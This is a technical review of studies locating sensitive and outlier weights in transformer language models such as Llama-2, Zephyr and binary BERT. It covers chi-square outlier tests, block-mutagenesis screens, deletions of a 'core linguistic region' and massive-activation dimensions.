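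Interactions between weights also follow rows and heads. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports that the large entries of the Hessian form blocks. Each block corresponds to one row in most of a transformer's matrices, and to one head in the query and key matrices. This means that weights in the same row or head tend to affect the loss jointly, but not that some rows are more sensitive than others.

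### Large weights follow a different pattern

*ICQuant* (Li, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) reports that weight outliers, the weights of unusually large magnitude, are spread evenly along the rows in most matrices, which at first seems to contradict a clustered pattern. In Llama-2-7B, the largest 5% of weights take up about half of the range that the rounded values must cover.

Their test divides each row into groups of 256 consecutive weights and marks the largest 6.25% of weights in the row, slightly more than the 5% used elsewhere in their work. A row of 4,096 weights then has 256 marked weights in 16 groups, so an even spread would put 16 in each. If $n_k$ is the number in group k, the chi-square statistic is

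$$\chi^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{16} \frac{(n_k-16)^2}{16}.$$

At the 0.05 significance level, the test rejects an even spread when the statistic exceeds about 25. The table gives the percentage of rows where this happens and the percentage expected if the positions were random.

| Matrix | Llama-2-7B | By chance | Llama-3-8B | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 3.38% | 3.2% | 3.01% | 3.2% |
| Up | 3.10% | 3.2% | 3.10% | 3.2% |
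| Down | 2.37% | 2.4% | 2.11% | 2.2% |
| Attention output | 62.15% | 3.2% | 95.25% | 3.2% |

Random positions give a rejection rate below the expected 5% because the standard test assumes that marked weights land independently, whereas two of them can't occupy the same position. This makes the counts slightly more even than the test assumes, which lowers the rejection rate more in longer rows because they have more groups.

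Outside the attention output matrices, the results are almost exactly what chance predicts. Li and colleagues also observe that larger models in the same family have lower rejection rates, but larger models have longer rows, which is enough to explain this. The attention output matrices don't follow the trend. In Llama 2, their rejection rates were 62% at 7 billion weights, 59% at 13 billion and 95% at 70 billion.

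Su and Wang's findings in *ROSE* (2026) likely explain the exception. They found that the large weights in the attention output matrix of Llama-2-7B's first layer form vertical bands. They found similar bands in Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, always in attention output matrices. The columns of these matrices are arranged by head, so bands would appear if some heads had larger output weights than others. A group of 256 columns covers two heads in these models, which is narrow enough for the chi-square test to detect the difference.

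### Why an even spread doesn't contradict the sensitivity maps

The chi-square test is based on the weights' magnitude, not their sensitivity. It also can't detect unusual rows, because it marks the same percentage of weights in each row. Multiplying every weight in one row by ten would leave the same positions marked and the result unchanged, even if that row then contained most of the largest weights in the matrix.

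The test would probably miss a single column of large weights, because the column would add at most one marked weight to one group in each row, and a group typically needs about 13 more than expected before the test rejects the row. The results therefore rule out broad bands in most matrices, but not narrow columns.

Li and colleagues compared the magnitude of weights with their sensitivity, measured by squared gradients, in two rows of Llama-2-7B. In both rows, the weights with extreme values were much less sensitive than those near the middle of the range. If the squared gradients roughly follow the product form, all weights in a row share an output factor, so the differences in sensitivity must come from the inputs. The largest weights in these rows would then tend to multiply small inputs.

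Two rows are too few to establish a general rule, although Li and colleagues describe them as representative. Squared gradients are also a better guide to the effect of rounding a weight than of deleting it, so deleting these large weights could still be harmful.

By contrast, *Minimizing the Hidden Cost of Scales* (2026) found that magnitude identified the weights that need high precision more reliably than a Hessian-based measure did. Both results can be true, because separating a large weight from its group narrows the range of the remaining weights, which can then be rounded more accurately. Storing a large weight in high precision can therefore help even when an error in that weight would do little harm.

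### Cherry parameters

Cui and Wang call the small group of influential weights "cherry" parameters. They sampled 4,096 weights at random from a matrix in Llama-2-7B and estimated each one's impact by its mean squared gradient. About 99% of the values were below 0.1, while a few were between 5 and 30. They found a similar imbalance in Llama-2-13B, Mistral, Gemma and the chat model Vicuna.

The imbalance was greater for impact than for magnitude or activation size. Cui and Wang measured it by dividing the average score of the top 1% of weights by the highest score among the other 99%. This ratio shows how far the top weights stand out, but not whether they share rows or columns. A random sample of 4,096 weights from a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can't show whether they do either, because it contains only one weight per column on average.

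They also checked whether the same weights stood out on different texts. For the top 1 in 256 weights, they measured the overlap between samples from the same dataset and between samples from different ones:

| Model | Same dataset | Different datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 84% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 75% | 66% |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 63% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 85% |
| Gemma-7B | 90% | 86% |

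Two random selections of this size would overlap by about 0.4%. The high overlap suggests that a sensitivity map depends mostly on the model, although changing the dataset still replaced almost a third of the selected weights in Llama-2-7B.

When Cui and Wang apply the idea to quantization, they choose whole columns. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, they average each column's impact over all rows and keep the 16 columns with the highest averages at full precision. This assumes that columns are a useful unit, and they do not compare choosing columns with choosing rows or individual weights.

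Choosing the columns by activation size gave almost the same perplexity as choosing them by impact, with 5.89 against 5.87 in one three-bit version of Llama-2-7B, while choosing them by weight magnitude gave 6.40. Most of the columns worth protecting therefore seem to have large inputs, as expected from the product form if differences between inputs dominate.

### A model whose weights are all the same size

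In most models, it is hard to separate the effect of a weight's size from the effect of its position. In *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied two binary versions of BERT, a Google transformer much smaller than current language models. Each weight in a binary matrix is either +α or −α, so differences in size cannot explain any pattern within the matrix.

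Gao and colleagues wanted to know which weights most need protection from memory errors that flip their sign. A flip changes a weight by 2α, so they estimated the resulting change in the loss as

$$|\Delta L| \approx 2\alpha\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|.$$

They then mapped the most critical 10% of weights in the first layer of BIT, a model they had tested on classifying sentences as positive or negative. In all six matrices, the critical weights formed lines along the axis that corresponds to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Each line contains the weights of one channel, which form a row in the first feed-forward matrix and a column in the second. The lines were sparse and spread across each whole matrix.

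The lines in the attention matrices formed bands 64 wide, which is the size of a head in BERT. Two of the twelve heads had many critical weights in all four attention matrices. A third had many in the query and key matrices, and a fourth had many only in the key matrix.

Unlike the map of Llama-65B, this one has head bands in the value matrix. The different measures could explain this, because a gradient includes how much the loss depends on each head's values and the SpQR score does not. But the models also differ in size, training and precision, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the measure.

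Gao and colleagues then tested whether rows and columns capture the pattern well enough to be useful. They reordered the matrices, without changing the model's output, so that the rows or columns with the most critical weights came first. After flipping 10% of the bits at random, they restored only complete rows or columns, starting from the front. The model always kept at least 98.3%, and usually over 99%, of the accuracy it had when they restored the same number of individually chosen weights.

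These percentages can make the clustering look stronger than it is, because they are shares of total accuracy, not of the improvement from protection. BIT lost at most 12 percentage points without protection, so it could keep most of its accuracy even if the selection were poor. The result is more convincing for the other model, BinaryBERT. With eight-bit activations, its accuracy on a two-choice task fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and restoring the best 5% of individual weights recovered 28 points. Restoring whole rows or columns instead would have recovered just over one point less.

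The map covers only one layer, and Gao and colleagues did not compare it with a shuffled version. They chose how many weights to mark in each matrix by searching for the numbers that maximized accuracy under errors. That search partly explains why some matrices have more marked weights than others, but it does not explain the lines within each matrix.

### Newer models

The results on weight magnitude have the broadest support. Li and colleagues repeated their test on nine models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 70 billion weights. In every model, rejections were rare except in the attention output matrices, where rejection rates ranged from 59% to 95%.

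Researchers have located the sensitive weights in fewer models. In *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026), Harder, Becking and colleagues compared maps of weight magnitude and influence for only one layer of Llama-7B, a model from 2023. They calculated influence by tracing the model's output back through its layers, which gives a score closely related to a weight multiplied by its gradient. Magnitude looked fairly uniform, while influence formed bands and clusters, most clearly in the feed-forward matrices. This is a useful check with a different measure, but they averaged the scores over blocks of neighbouring weights, so their maps can't show whether a whole row is sensitive or only a few extreme weights within it.

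None of these later studies repeated the tests for partial rows or for the pattern that repeats every 64 rows. Similar head stripes appear in binary BERT, but not yet in a map of a recent language model. The tests of where large or sensitive weights lie cover no models newer than Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, both from 2024.

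## What did a screen of every block in two models find?

Hu and colleagues changed the weights of Llama-2-7B and Zephyr, a chat model of similar size that Hugging Face trained from Mistral-7B, and looked at what each model then wrote. Their method comes from the mutagenesis screen in genetics, in which researchers alter an organism's genes one after another and note which changes have a visible effect. The maps of Llama-65B and Llama-2-7B rely instead on formulas that estimate how much a change to a weight would matter.

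### How the screen worked

Llama-2-7B has about 6.5 billion weights in its attention and feed-forward matrices, far too many to test individually, so Hu and colleagues changed them in blocks of 64 rows by 64 columns, or 4,096 weights at a time. They set every weight in a block to the largest value in its matrix and ran the model. They also tried zero and the matrix's smallest value, which is negative. The blocks did not overlap, and together they covered all 224 matrices, seven in each of the 32 layers.

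The number of blocks follows from the sizes of the matrices. Zephyr has smaller key and value matrices than Llama-2-7B but larger feed-forward ones.

| | Llama-2-7B | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks per layer | 16,384 | 10,240 |
| Feed-forward blocks per layer | 33,024 | 43,008 |
| Blocks in the whole model | 1,581,056 | 1,703,936 |
| Maximum and minimum changes | 3,162,112 | 3,407,872 |

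Hu and colleagues used seven tests, some of them on only one model. In two, the model had to write the same sorting program in Python, with different random seeds, and in a third it had to write the program in Java. In three more, it had to describe the life cycle of the fruit fly Drosophila, the work of Isaac Newton, or the role of the protein p53 in cancer. The last test was a set of 21 multiple-choice questions on international law, 14 of which the intact model answered correctly.

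A change counted as having an effect if the output differed at all from the intact model's, even by one word or one of the 21 answers.

### How often a change had an effect

For the Drosophila prompt, Hu and colleagues analysed 127,350 maximum and minimum changes that altered Llama-2-7B's text and 136,522 that altered Zephyr's, about 4% of those possible in each model. The true proportions that alter the text are probably higher, because when several changes produced exactly the same text, they kept at most three.

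In most cases, zeroing a block altered the text several orders of magnitude less often than the maximum change did. So at least 99% of blocks could usually be zeroed without changing a word, even if every maximum change had altered the text. Hu and colleagues therefore excluded zeroing from the rest of their analysis.

Most of the effects were very weak, and the way the models generated text helps explain why even a weak disturbance could register. Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for everything except the multiple-choice questions, so the software drew each token at random, choosing likelier tokens more often. A fixed seed kept the random numbers the same from run to run. Suppose a word has a probability of 60% and the software chooses it whenever the random number is below 0.6. If the number is 0.599, a fall in the probability to 59.8% switches the word, and the rest of the text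 may change with it. In a text of 140 tokens with one such boundary per token, the closest draw would typically lie within about 0.4 percentage points of its boundary.

Sampling can't be the whole explanation, because zeroing a block also shifts the probabilities a little, and that almost never changed the text. But sampling does make the counts hard to compare between prompts. The Newton and p53 texts could run to 300 tokens and the others to 150, so they had about twice as many chances to change. Code prompts produced fewer effects than descriptions, perhaps because each token in a program was more predictable to the models.

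The maps for different prompts were partly alike. Llama-2-7B's maps agreed most between the two Python tests, next most between Python and Java, and less between code and descriptions. The agreement score is inflated because it counts blocks that had no effect under either prompt as agreement. Two unrelated maps in which 90% of blocks had no effect would still agree on at least 81% of blocks.

### Rows and columns

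Hu and colleagues report that, in every matrix of both models, the changes that had an effect clustered in rows and columns. Their clearest examples are in the value matrices, where columns 22 and 39 of the map stood out in several layers of Llama-2-7B, as did column 32 in Zephyr. Many blocks in these columns were sensitive to both the maximum and the minimum, whereas most blocks elsewhere responded to only one.

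Each column of the map covers 64 columns of weights. Column 32 in Zephyr's value matrix must refer to the matrix's 4,096 inputs, because its 1,024 outputs make only 16 rows of blocks. That column covers dimensions 2048 to 2111 of the residual stream. A sensitive dimension should recur across layers, and columns 22 and 39 in Llama-2-7B do contain dimensions 1415 and 2533, where the massive activations are. One figure caption gives column 23 instead of 22, and Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

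Rows of blocks also stood out elsewhere. In the key matrix of Llama-2-7B's layer 5, for example, the same rows were sensitive under different prompts. Each row of blocks in that matrix covers half an attention head. If whole heads were sensitive, the sensitive rows should come in adjacent pairs, but Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

Their findings on the gate matrix are harder to interpret. In layer 28 of Zephyr, every change that affected the multiple-choice answers lay in two rows of the gate matrix, which Hu and colleagues describe as an exception to the usual columns. If "row" refers to the transposed picture, the two rows are columns and there is no exception, but if it refers to the stored matrix, they are two groups of 64 channels. Hu and colleagues also found gate columns that recurred across layers during the multiple-choice test. This makes sense if the columns are dimensions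 rather than channels, since each layer has its own channels, but that reading would require "column" to refer to the stored matrix. Hu and colleagues attribute this result to Zephyr in the main text but to Llama-2-7B in the caption.

### The most damaging changes

Hu and colleagues also looked separately at the changes that did serious harm. On the multiple-choice test, they marked changes that lowered the score below 10 and changes that made the model write something other than A, B, C or D. For the descriptions, they counted how often each word appeared and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts. This similarity is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words.

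On both measures, the harmful changes lay mostly along the same axes, and milder harm tended to occur in the same rows or columns as severe harm. The value matrices were especially vulnerable. In most of them, the lowest multiple-choice scores came from changes in column 39 for Llama-2-7B and column 32 for Zephyr.

Only 421 of the changes tried in Llama-2-7B (about one in 7,500) and 922 in Zephyr (about one in 3,700) caused severe damage on both kinds of task, defined as a similarity below 0.5 on the Drosophila text and a score of 8 or less on the questions. These changes occurred in only 21 of Llama-2-7B's matrices and 14 of Zephyr's. In each model, over 90% of them were on columns in at most four matrices.

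Chance alone wouldn't produce this much concentration. If 421 changes fell at random among the blocks of Llama-2-7B, they would land in about 175 of the 224 matrices. A single column of a value matrix has 64 blocks, so it can account for at most 128 changes, counting each block's maximum and minimum separately. Three such columns, if completely sensitive, would account for 384 of the 421 changes, or 91%. The published totals could therefore come mostly from a few columns that are sensitive from top to bottom.

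This is the screen's strongest evidence for clustering. It doesn't depend on tiny shifts in sampling, because a model counted as damaged only if it lost at least six of its 14 correct answers and also wrote a very different description.

### Why the maximum and minimum changes form opposite patterns

Many maps also had a subtler structure, which Hu and colleagues call correlative complementary patterns. In two complementary columns, if the maximum has an effect in one column, the minimum tends to have an effect in the same row of the other. The same holds for pairs of rows. The patterns can occur in any attention or feed-forward matrix and are usually clearer in the middle and later layers.

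The outer-product argument predicts such patterns. Suppose a rival word is close to replacing one of the sampled words, and let $g_i$ be the slope of the rival's probability p with respect to output i of the matrix. A block covers a set of rows R and a set of columns C. Setting all its weights to the value v changes the rival's probability by about

$$\Delta p \approx v \left(\sum_{i \in R} g_i\right)\left(\sum_{j \in C} x_j\right).$$

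This leaves out the loss of the old weights, which is usually small, as the zero changes show. The maximum makes v positive and the minimum makes it negative. If the text changes only when the rival becomes more likely, the signs of the two sums determine which change has an effect:

| | Inputs sum to +3 | Inputs sum to −3 | Inputs sum to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes sum to +2 | maximum | minimum | neither |
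| Slopes sum to −2 | minimum | maximum | neither |

The first two columns complement each other, and so do the two rows. A column with a very large input sum will have effects along most of its length. If the sum is large enough, pushing the output in either direction may change the text, which would explain why both the maximum and the minimum had effects in column 39.

The formula may also explain why the patterns in Llama-2-7B's feed-forward matrices were noticeably stronger in one of the Python tests than in the other, although only the random seed differed. A new seed changes which word is closest to switching. The pattern should be sharp when one such word decides the outcome and blurred when several do, since each has its own slopes and inputs. Hu and colleagues did not test this, but they could by recording where each altered text first differs from the original.

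To make the patterns visible, they chose the row or column that correlated best with the others and sorted the rest by their correlation with it. Sorting creates some apparent order even in random data. In a down matrix with 172 columns of 64 blocks each, chance would produce correlations of up to about 0.3, positive or negative. Comparing the picture with one of a shuffled matrix sorted the same way would show how much of the pattern is real.

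### The gate matrix

When Hu and colleagues sorted the matrices, most showed a roughly symmetrical pattern. The gate matrix showed a lopsided pattern when sorted along one axis and a clean separation of maximum and minimum changes when sorted along the other. The researchers suggest that the SiLU activation function may be responsible.

The calculation in the feed-forward block supports this. A maximum change adds the same amount, with the sign of the input sum, to 64 entries in the gate's list. If the sum is positive, the entries rise, SiLU lets them through, and the 64 channels can become far more active. If the sum is negative, SiLU brings the entries close to zero, and the model loses only what those channels were already contributing. Large effects therefore need a maximum change where the input sum is positive and a minimum change where it is negative, whichever channels are involved.

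Sorting the inputs would then separate the two kinds of change, while the channels would look too similar to split into opposite groups. The up matrix should not show this pattern because its output doesn't pass through SiLU. The captions are consistent with this account if their rows and columns follow PyTorch's order, but the main text gives a different axis for one panel, so the published figures neither confirm the account nor rule it out.

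Some whole matrices were also more sensitive to one kind of change. Hu and colleagues classed 14% of Llama-2-7B's matrices as biased toward the maximum and 19% toward the minimum. In Zephyr, the figures were 14% and 11%. Their threshold is low: a matrix counts as biased toward the maximum if it has a little more than five blocks that respond only to the maximum for every four that respond only to the minimum. The bias still persisted across prompts, though it could reverse from one layer to the next. In Llama-2-7B's down matrices, layers 24 and 26 were more sensitive to the maximum and layer 25 to the minimum.

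A simple cause would be that the largest positive and negative weights differ in size. If a matrix's maximum is 1.0 and its minimum is −0.5, changing the maximum disturbs the output about twice as much as changing the minimum, whatever the prompt. Comparing the sizes of these two weights in each matrix would test this without running the model.

### Vulnerable is not the same as important

The screen shows where large new weights harm a model, but the existing weights in those places may do very little. Suppose an input is usually 100 and the model has learned to multiply it by 0.001. Deleting that weight changes the output by 0.1, while raising it to 0.5 changes the output by about 50. A column of such weights would stand out in the screen even though they contribute little to the output. Setting weights to zero is a better test of the existing weights, and it rarely had any effect.

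The screen's maps, like maps of squared gradients, are therefore better evidence about sensitivity to added errors than about which weights an engineer could delete.

Stripes can't simply reflect where the large weights are, because every block in a matrix receives the same new value. The bands of large weights that Su and Wang found in attention output matrices would produce stripes here only if removing those weights mattered.

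The changes are very large. Even if the 16.8 million weights in a Llama-2-7B attention matrix followed a normal distribution, the largest would be over five standard deviations from the mean, and real matrices have outliers beyond that. But a model can still work after a great deal of damage. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) overwrote eight whole rows of a down matrix in a 27-billion-weight model with random numbers. The model broke when the numbers had a standard deviation 200 times that of the matrix. With the two smaller standard deviations tested, it solved about as many easy problems as before. Hu and colleagues' test could still have detected this weaker damage, because it counts a changed word as well as a wrong answer.

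A more precise test would avoid sampling. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes one that sets a single weight to zero and compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after at every position in the same text. This measures the size of each effect. The screen records only whether the text changed, so a column slightly above the threshold can look the same as one far above it.

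### Missing controls

Hu and colleagues show most of the clustering in pictures and don't compare it with chance. The claim that every matrix has enriched rows and columns needs a statistical test, though a column that is sensitive along its entire length hardly does.

Shuffling the marked blocks would be enough to test whether they share rows and columns. Testing whether a sensitive place has a special function or just receives a larger disturbance would require a different control. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used one in image recognition, comparing the effect of removing each processing block's output with the effects of ten shuffled disturbances of the same size. In three blocks of one model, removing the output and applying the shuffled disturbances had statistically indistinguishable effects on accuracy. In a language model, an equivalent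 control would scale each change so that it altered the matrix's output by the same total amount. If the columns with large inputs then no longer stood out, the size of the inputs would account for their sensitivity.

### Tests on other models

No one seems to have replicated the screen directly, and the January 2026 revision by Hu and colleagues still covers the same two models, both from 2023. The nearest independent map, by Harder and colleagues, shows a layer of Llama-7B, but its blocks of 512 × 512 weights are 64 times as large as the screen's.

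*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) tested damage to five newer models of about a billion weights each, from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. It zeroed 25% to 100% of the weights in one matrix at a time, for all seven types of matrix. Because it chose the weights at random from the whole matrix, the results can show differences between matrices and between layers, but not between rows or columns.

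These studies do suggest that the type of matrix matters. In *Assessing the Effects of Corrupted Parameters in a Large Language Model*, corrupting Llama-3.2-1B's feed-forward matrices did more harm than corrupting its attention matrices, and the down matrices were the most sensitive. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of hardware errors, reports that components followed by normalization are much less resilient than others, because one huge error can make normalization shrink all the other entries. The two matrices that write to the residual stream would therefore be less resilient. Hu and colleagues instead found the value matrices especially vulnerable, perhaps because their test used one extreme value across a whole block.

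The studies differ on which layers matter most. Later layers mattered more in the Llama-3.2-1B experiments, while *ReaLM* found earlier layers more vulnerable. In Llama-2-7B's feed-forward matrices, Hu and colleagues found the fewest effects in layers 0 and 20 to 25, but in Zephyr the effects were spread much more evenly.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) points to damage that the screen could have missed. The researchers identified small sets of critical neurons, mostly in the down matrices of the outer layers. Disabling any one neuron had little effect, but disabling the whole set made the model collapse. Hu and colleagues changed one block at a time, so they couldn't detect blocks in different parts of the model that ruin it only when changed together.

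## What happens when whole dimensions are removed?

Hu and colleagues changed one small block of weights at a time. Two studies from Fudan University instead deleted or scrambled whole rows and columns in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues both concluded that about 1% of the weights form a "core linguistic region", which the model needs to produce language at all.

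### How the two studies chose the weights

Both teams trained the models further on Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese, with up to 100,000 text samples for each language. Zhang and colleagues then selected the weights in each matrix with the highest first-order scores summed over this training.

Zhao and colleagues had ranked the weights differently, choosing those that changed least during the training as a percentage of their original value. They reasoned that the basic rules of human language are the same in old and new training text, so the weights that encode those rules should barely move. A simpler possibility is that these weights are just the largest ones, since algorithms such as AdamW move most weights by roughly similar amounts. Neither study compared its chosen weights with an equal number chosen by size.

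Under both rankings, the chosen weights visibly clustered in certain rows and columns of the attention and feed-forward matrices. In the attention output matrix, they clustered on a few heads, which differed from layer to layer. Each point on these maps shows the share of chosen weights in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, so the maps are much finer than those of Llama-65B. The outer-product argument implies that a score containing both the input and the output gradient should produce such stripes, but neither team compared its maps with shuffled ones.

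### Collapse in thirty languages

The models collapsed in all 30 languages that Zhang and colleagues tested when the top 3% of weights were deleted. Scores rose above 40,000 in the eleven languages of their main text, but a few in the full set are lower. In English, for example, the 7B model's score rose from 7.65 to 16,573.

That is still a complete collapse. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. At this level, perplexity no longer measures how badly a model is damaged, since deleting 1% of the weights gave an English perplexity of 512,756, far worse than deleting 3%.

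English and 23 of the other languages were not among the six used for the ranking. The chosen weights therefore matter to the model in general. This could be because they hold rules common to all languages, or because nothing in the model works without them.

### Deleting whole rows and columns

Zhang and colleagues next deleted the rows or columns that contained the most top-scoring weights. Rows in their matrices correspond to inputs, so their rows are columns in PyTorch's convention. In their main test, they deleted rows of the query, key and value matrices and columns of the attention output matrix. These all correspond to coordinates of attention heads. They also deleted rows of the down matrix, which correspond to dimensions of the residual stream.

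They call this removing a "dimension", but it mixes two kinds of axis and affects every layer. In the 13B model, removing one line from each of these five matrices in all 40 layers deletes 200 lines, or about 1.4 million weights. This is only about 0.01% of the model, but it raised perplexity to 5,218. Deleting random lines, or lines with middling or low scores, left perplexity at about 5.86. In the 7B model, the corresponding perplexities were 848 and about 6.45.

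The effect of disturbing a single line depends heavily on how the line is chosen. When Zhao and colleagues disturbed the line in each matrix with the largest number of weights that had changed little, the 13B model's perplexity rose only to 8.27. Disturbing three lines per matrix raised it to 175.

### Sparing the outlier dimensions

The massive activations in Llama-2-13B occur in dimensions 2100 and 4743. To test whether removing these two dimensions caused the whole collapse, Zhang and colleagues repeated the deletions but left both intact. The table gives the 13B model's perplexity for different numbers of lines deleted per matrix.

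| Lines deleted | Outliers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head coordinates in attention, dimensions in the down matrix | deleted | 5,218 | 37,344 | 41,841 | 62,580 |
| | spared | 11.1 | 77.5 | 591 | 513,998 |
| Dimensions in all three feed-forward matrices | deleted | 155 | 33,996 | 32,573 | 524,868 |
| | spared | 6.1 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 45.4 |
| Dimensions in the attention matrices | deleted | 17.6 | 313 | 526 | 5,841 |
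| | spared | 13.7 | 64.0 | 163 | 2,675 |
| Head coordinates in attention only | deleted | 10.9 | 44.4 | 33.5 | 119 |
| | spared | 10.9 | 44.4 | 29.8 | 121 |

(Another table in the same paper gives 465,740 instead of 62,580.)

When one line is removed from each matrix, the two outlier dimensions cause nearly all the damage. Sparing them cuts the perplexity from 5,218 to 11.1, and deleting only the head coordinates already gives 10.9. The effect is strongest in the feed-forward matrices, where the model still works fairly well after losing five ordinary dimensions.

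The outliers don't explain all of the damage, because deleting ten lines per matrix makes the model collapse even when the outliers are spared. The model can also apparently compensate for losing either head coordinates or feed-forward dimensions, but not both at once. Deleting ten head coordinates gives a perplexity of 121 and deleting ten ordinary dimensions from the feed-forward matrices gives 45.4, but deleting head coordinates together with rows of the down matrix gives 513,998.

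The last pair of rows in the table is not a real control, because number 2100 on the head axis is a coordinate inside one of the heads and is unrelated to dimension 2100 of the stream. Sparing it should therefore make little difference.

In the 7B version of the test, Zhang and colleagues spared dimensions 1512 and 2533, but *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* places that model's massive activations in 1415 and 2533. Some of the remaining damage may therefore come from dimension 1415, which they did not spare.

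### Dimensions 2100 and 4743

Both teams also tested dimensions of the 13B model one at a time. For each dimension, they disturbed the corresponding row of the attention output matrix and the down matrix in every layer. Zhang and colleagues specify that they filled the row with random numbers. Only these two matrices write to the stream, so the test corrupts everything the model adds to that dimension.

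Removing dimension 2100 or 4743 did far more damage than removing any other dimension tested, including the other three of the five most harmful. Removing dimension 2800 or 4200, both chosen at random, had almost no effect. The teams searched the highly ranked dimensions rather than all 5,120, so they could have missed other harmful ones.

The test changes 80 rows at once, so it can't show which layers matter. The damage could come from a single row in one layer, or even from one weight, since the destructive weight that Yu and colleagues list for this model is in row 4743.

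### The normalization weight

The most striking result concerns a weight that isn't in any of the seven matrices. Before each block, the model normalizes the stream by the rule

$$\hat{x}_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j}{\mathrm{rms}(x)},$$

where rms(x) is the root mean square of all the entries and γ_j is a learned weight for dimension j. Zhao and colleagues took the weight for dimension 2100 before the attention block in layer 1 (counting from zero) and reset it to 1, its value before training. Perplexity rose from 5.865 to 83,224. Multiplying the weight by 10 instead gave 4,363. The same changes in layer 0 did nothing, and neither did changes to the weights for dimensions 2800 and 4200 in layer 1.

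Zhang and colleagues describe this as a slight modification to a single parameter, but that parameter, γ_j, multiplies an input shared by the query, key and value matrices. Changing it has the same effect as rescaling column 2100 in all three matrices, a total of 15,360 weights.

The change is probably also large. Resetting the weight to 1 did more harm than multiplying it by 10, which suggests that the weight started below 0.1 and that the reset increased it more than tenfold. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in other models, where the normalization weights for outlier dimensions are far below average, in one case 0.006 against 1. The test therefore shows the effect of amplifying a dimension that the model normally scales down. Like the screen by Hu and colleagues, it measures vulnerability to a large disturbance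 rather than what the existing weight contributes.

It is not clear why this layer is so sensitive. The altered weight is in the second layer, and the massive activations in the 13B model first appear after the fourth, so the weight can't be amplifying them directly. Changing it may stop them from forming properly.

### Are these dimensions necessary, or do they hold knowledge of language?

The deletions show that the model can't work without certain dimensions, but not that those dimensions store knowledge of language, because a dimension can be indispensable without storing anything about grammar or meaning.

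*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* describes a test that separates the two claims for the outlier dimensions by changing the massive activations at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised the 13B model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, but replacing them with their average over many texts left it at 4.88. Since the same values work for every text, these activations carry no information about any particular text and act as constants that the rest of the model depends on.

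Qiu and colleagues propose one reason why a model might need such constants. A huge entry raises the root mean square, so normalization shrinks all the other entries. Suppose a token's stream has 5,120 entries, two of them at 1,264 and 781, as measured in the 13B model, and the rest at that model's median of 0.4. The root mean square is then about 21. Without the two large entries it would be 0.4, and the other entries would be about 50 times larger after normalization. Qiu and colleagues mostly studied dimensions that are large for nearly every token, whereas the 13B model's massive activations occur only on the first token, but the arithmetic is the same.

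These findings don't settle what the ordinary rows and columns do. Replacing their outputs with averages instead of zeros would show whether they too supply constants, but neither Fudan study did this.

A repair experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about the region as a whole. They zeroed the top 1% of weights in the 7B model, which raised its English perplexity into the millions, and then trained it only on Chinese text. When the zeroed weights could change, 2,000 samples brought English perplexity down to 14.4, close to the 14.0 of a model that had lost only low-scoring weights. When the zeroed weights were fixed at zero, 200,000 samples restored the model's Chinese but left its English perplexity at 5,302.

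Training on 2,000 samples of Chinese could hardly have taught the model English again, so most of its knowledge of English must have survived in the other weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the region encodes competence in many languages, but the quick recovery fits a region that supplies something every language needs and that training can easily rebuild, whether general rules or a few constants. Their smaller regions for single languages are better evidence of stored knowledge, because removing one mainly harms that language and its close relatives.

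The deletion also did less lasting harm than the English score of 5,302 suggests, because long training on Chinese makes the model forget English anyway. The comparison model's English score had risen to 488 after 200,000 samples.

### Tests on newer models

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models, replacing massive activations with either zeros or their averages. Zeroing them raised perplexity from 7.26 to 18,441 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B. Perplexity rose only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 5.49 to 5.52 in Google's Gemma-3-12B. Using averages preserved performance almost perfectly in nearly every case. Dependence on a few outlier dimensions is therefore common but not universal, and Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that distinguishes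 the models that collapse from those that don't.

The attention mechanism seems to be part of the reason. In *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.3 billion weights that differed in how they pass information between tokens. In a model with standard attention, they removed the dominant dimension from the input to the query, key and value matrices, which is equivalent to deleting one column from each matrix. Perplexity rose by 2,765%, but by only 7.9% when they replaced the dimension's values with their average.

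Removing the dimension for the queries and keys alone caused a rise of 1,691%, against 7.6% for the values alone. The dimension therefore affects which tokens a head attends to much more than what it copies from them. A recurrent model, which replaces attention with a running memory that gradually fades, lost only 9.9% from the full removal. Since that model also processes language, the dependence seems to come from standard attention rather than from language itself.

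Su, Sun and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) that in models combining linear and standard attention, the largest entries of the residual stream peak just before each standard attention layer. Deleting only the four largest entries at each of these points cut average accuracy by 22% to 64%.

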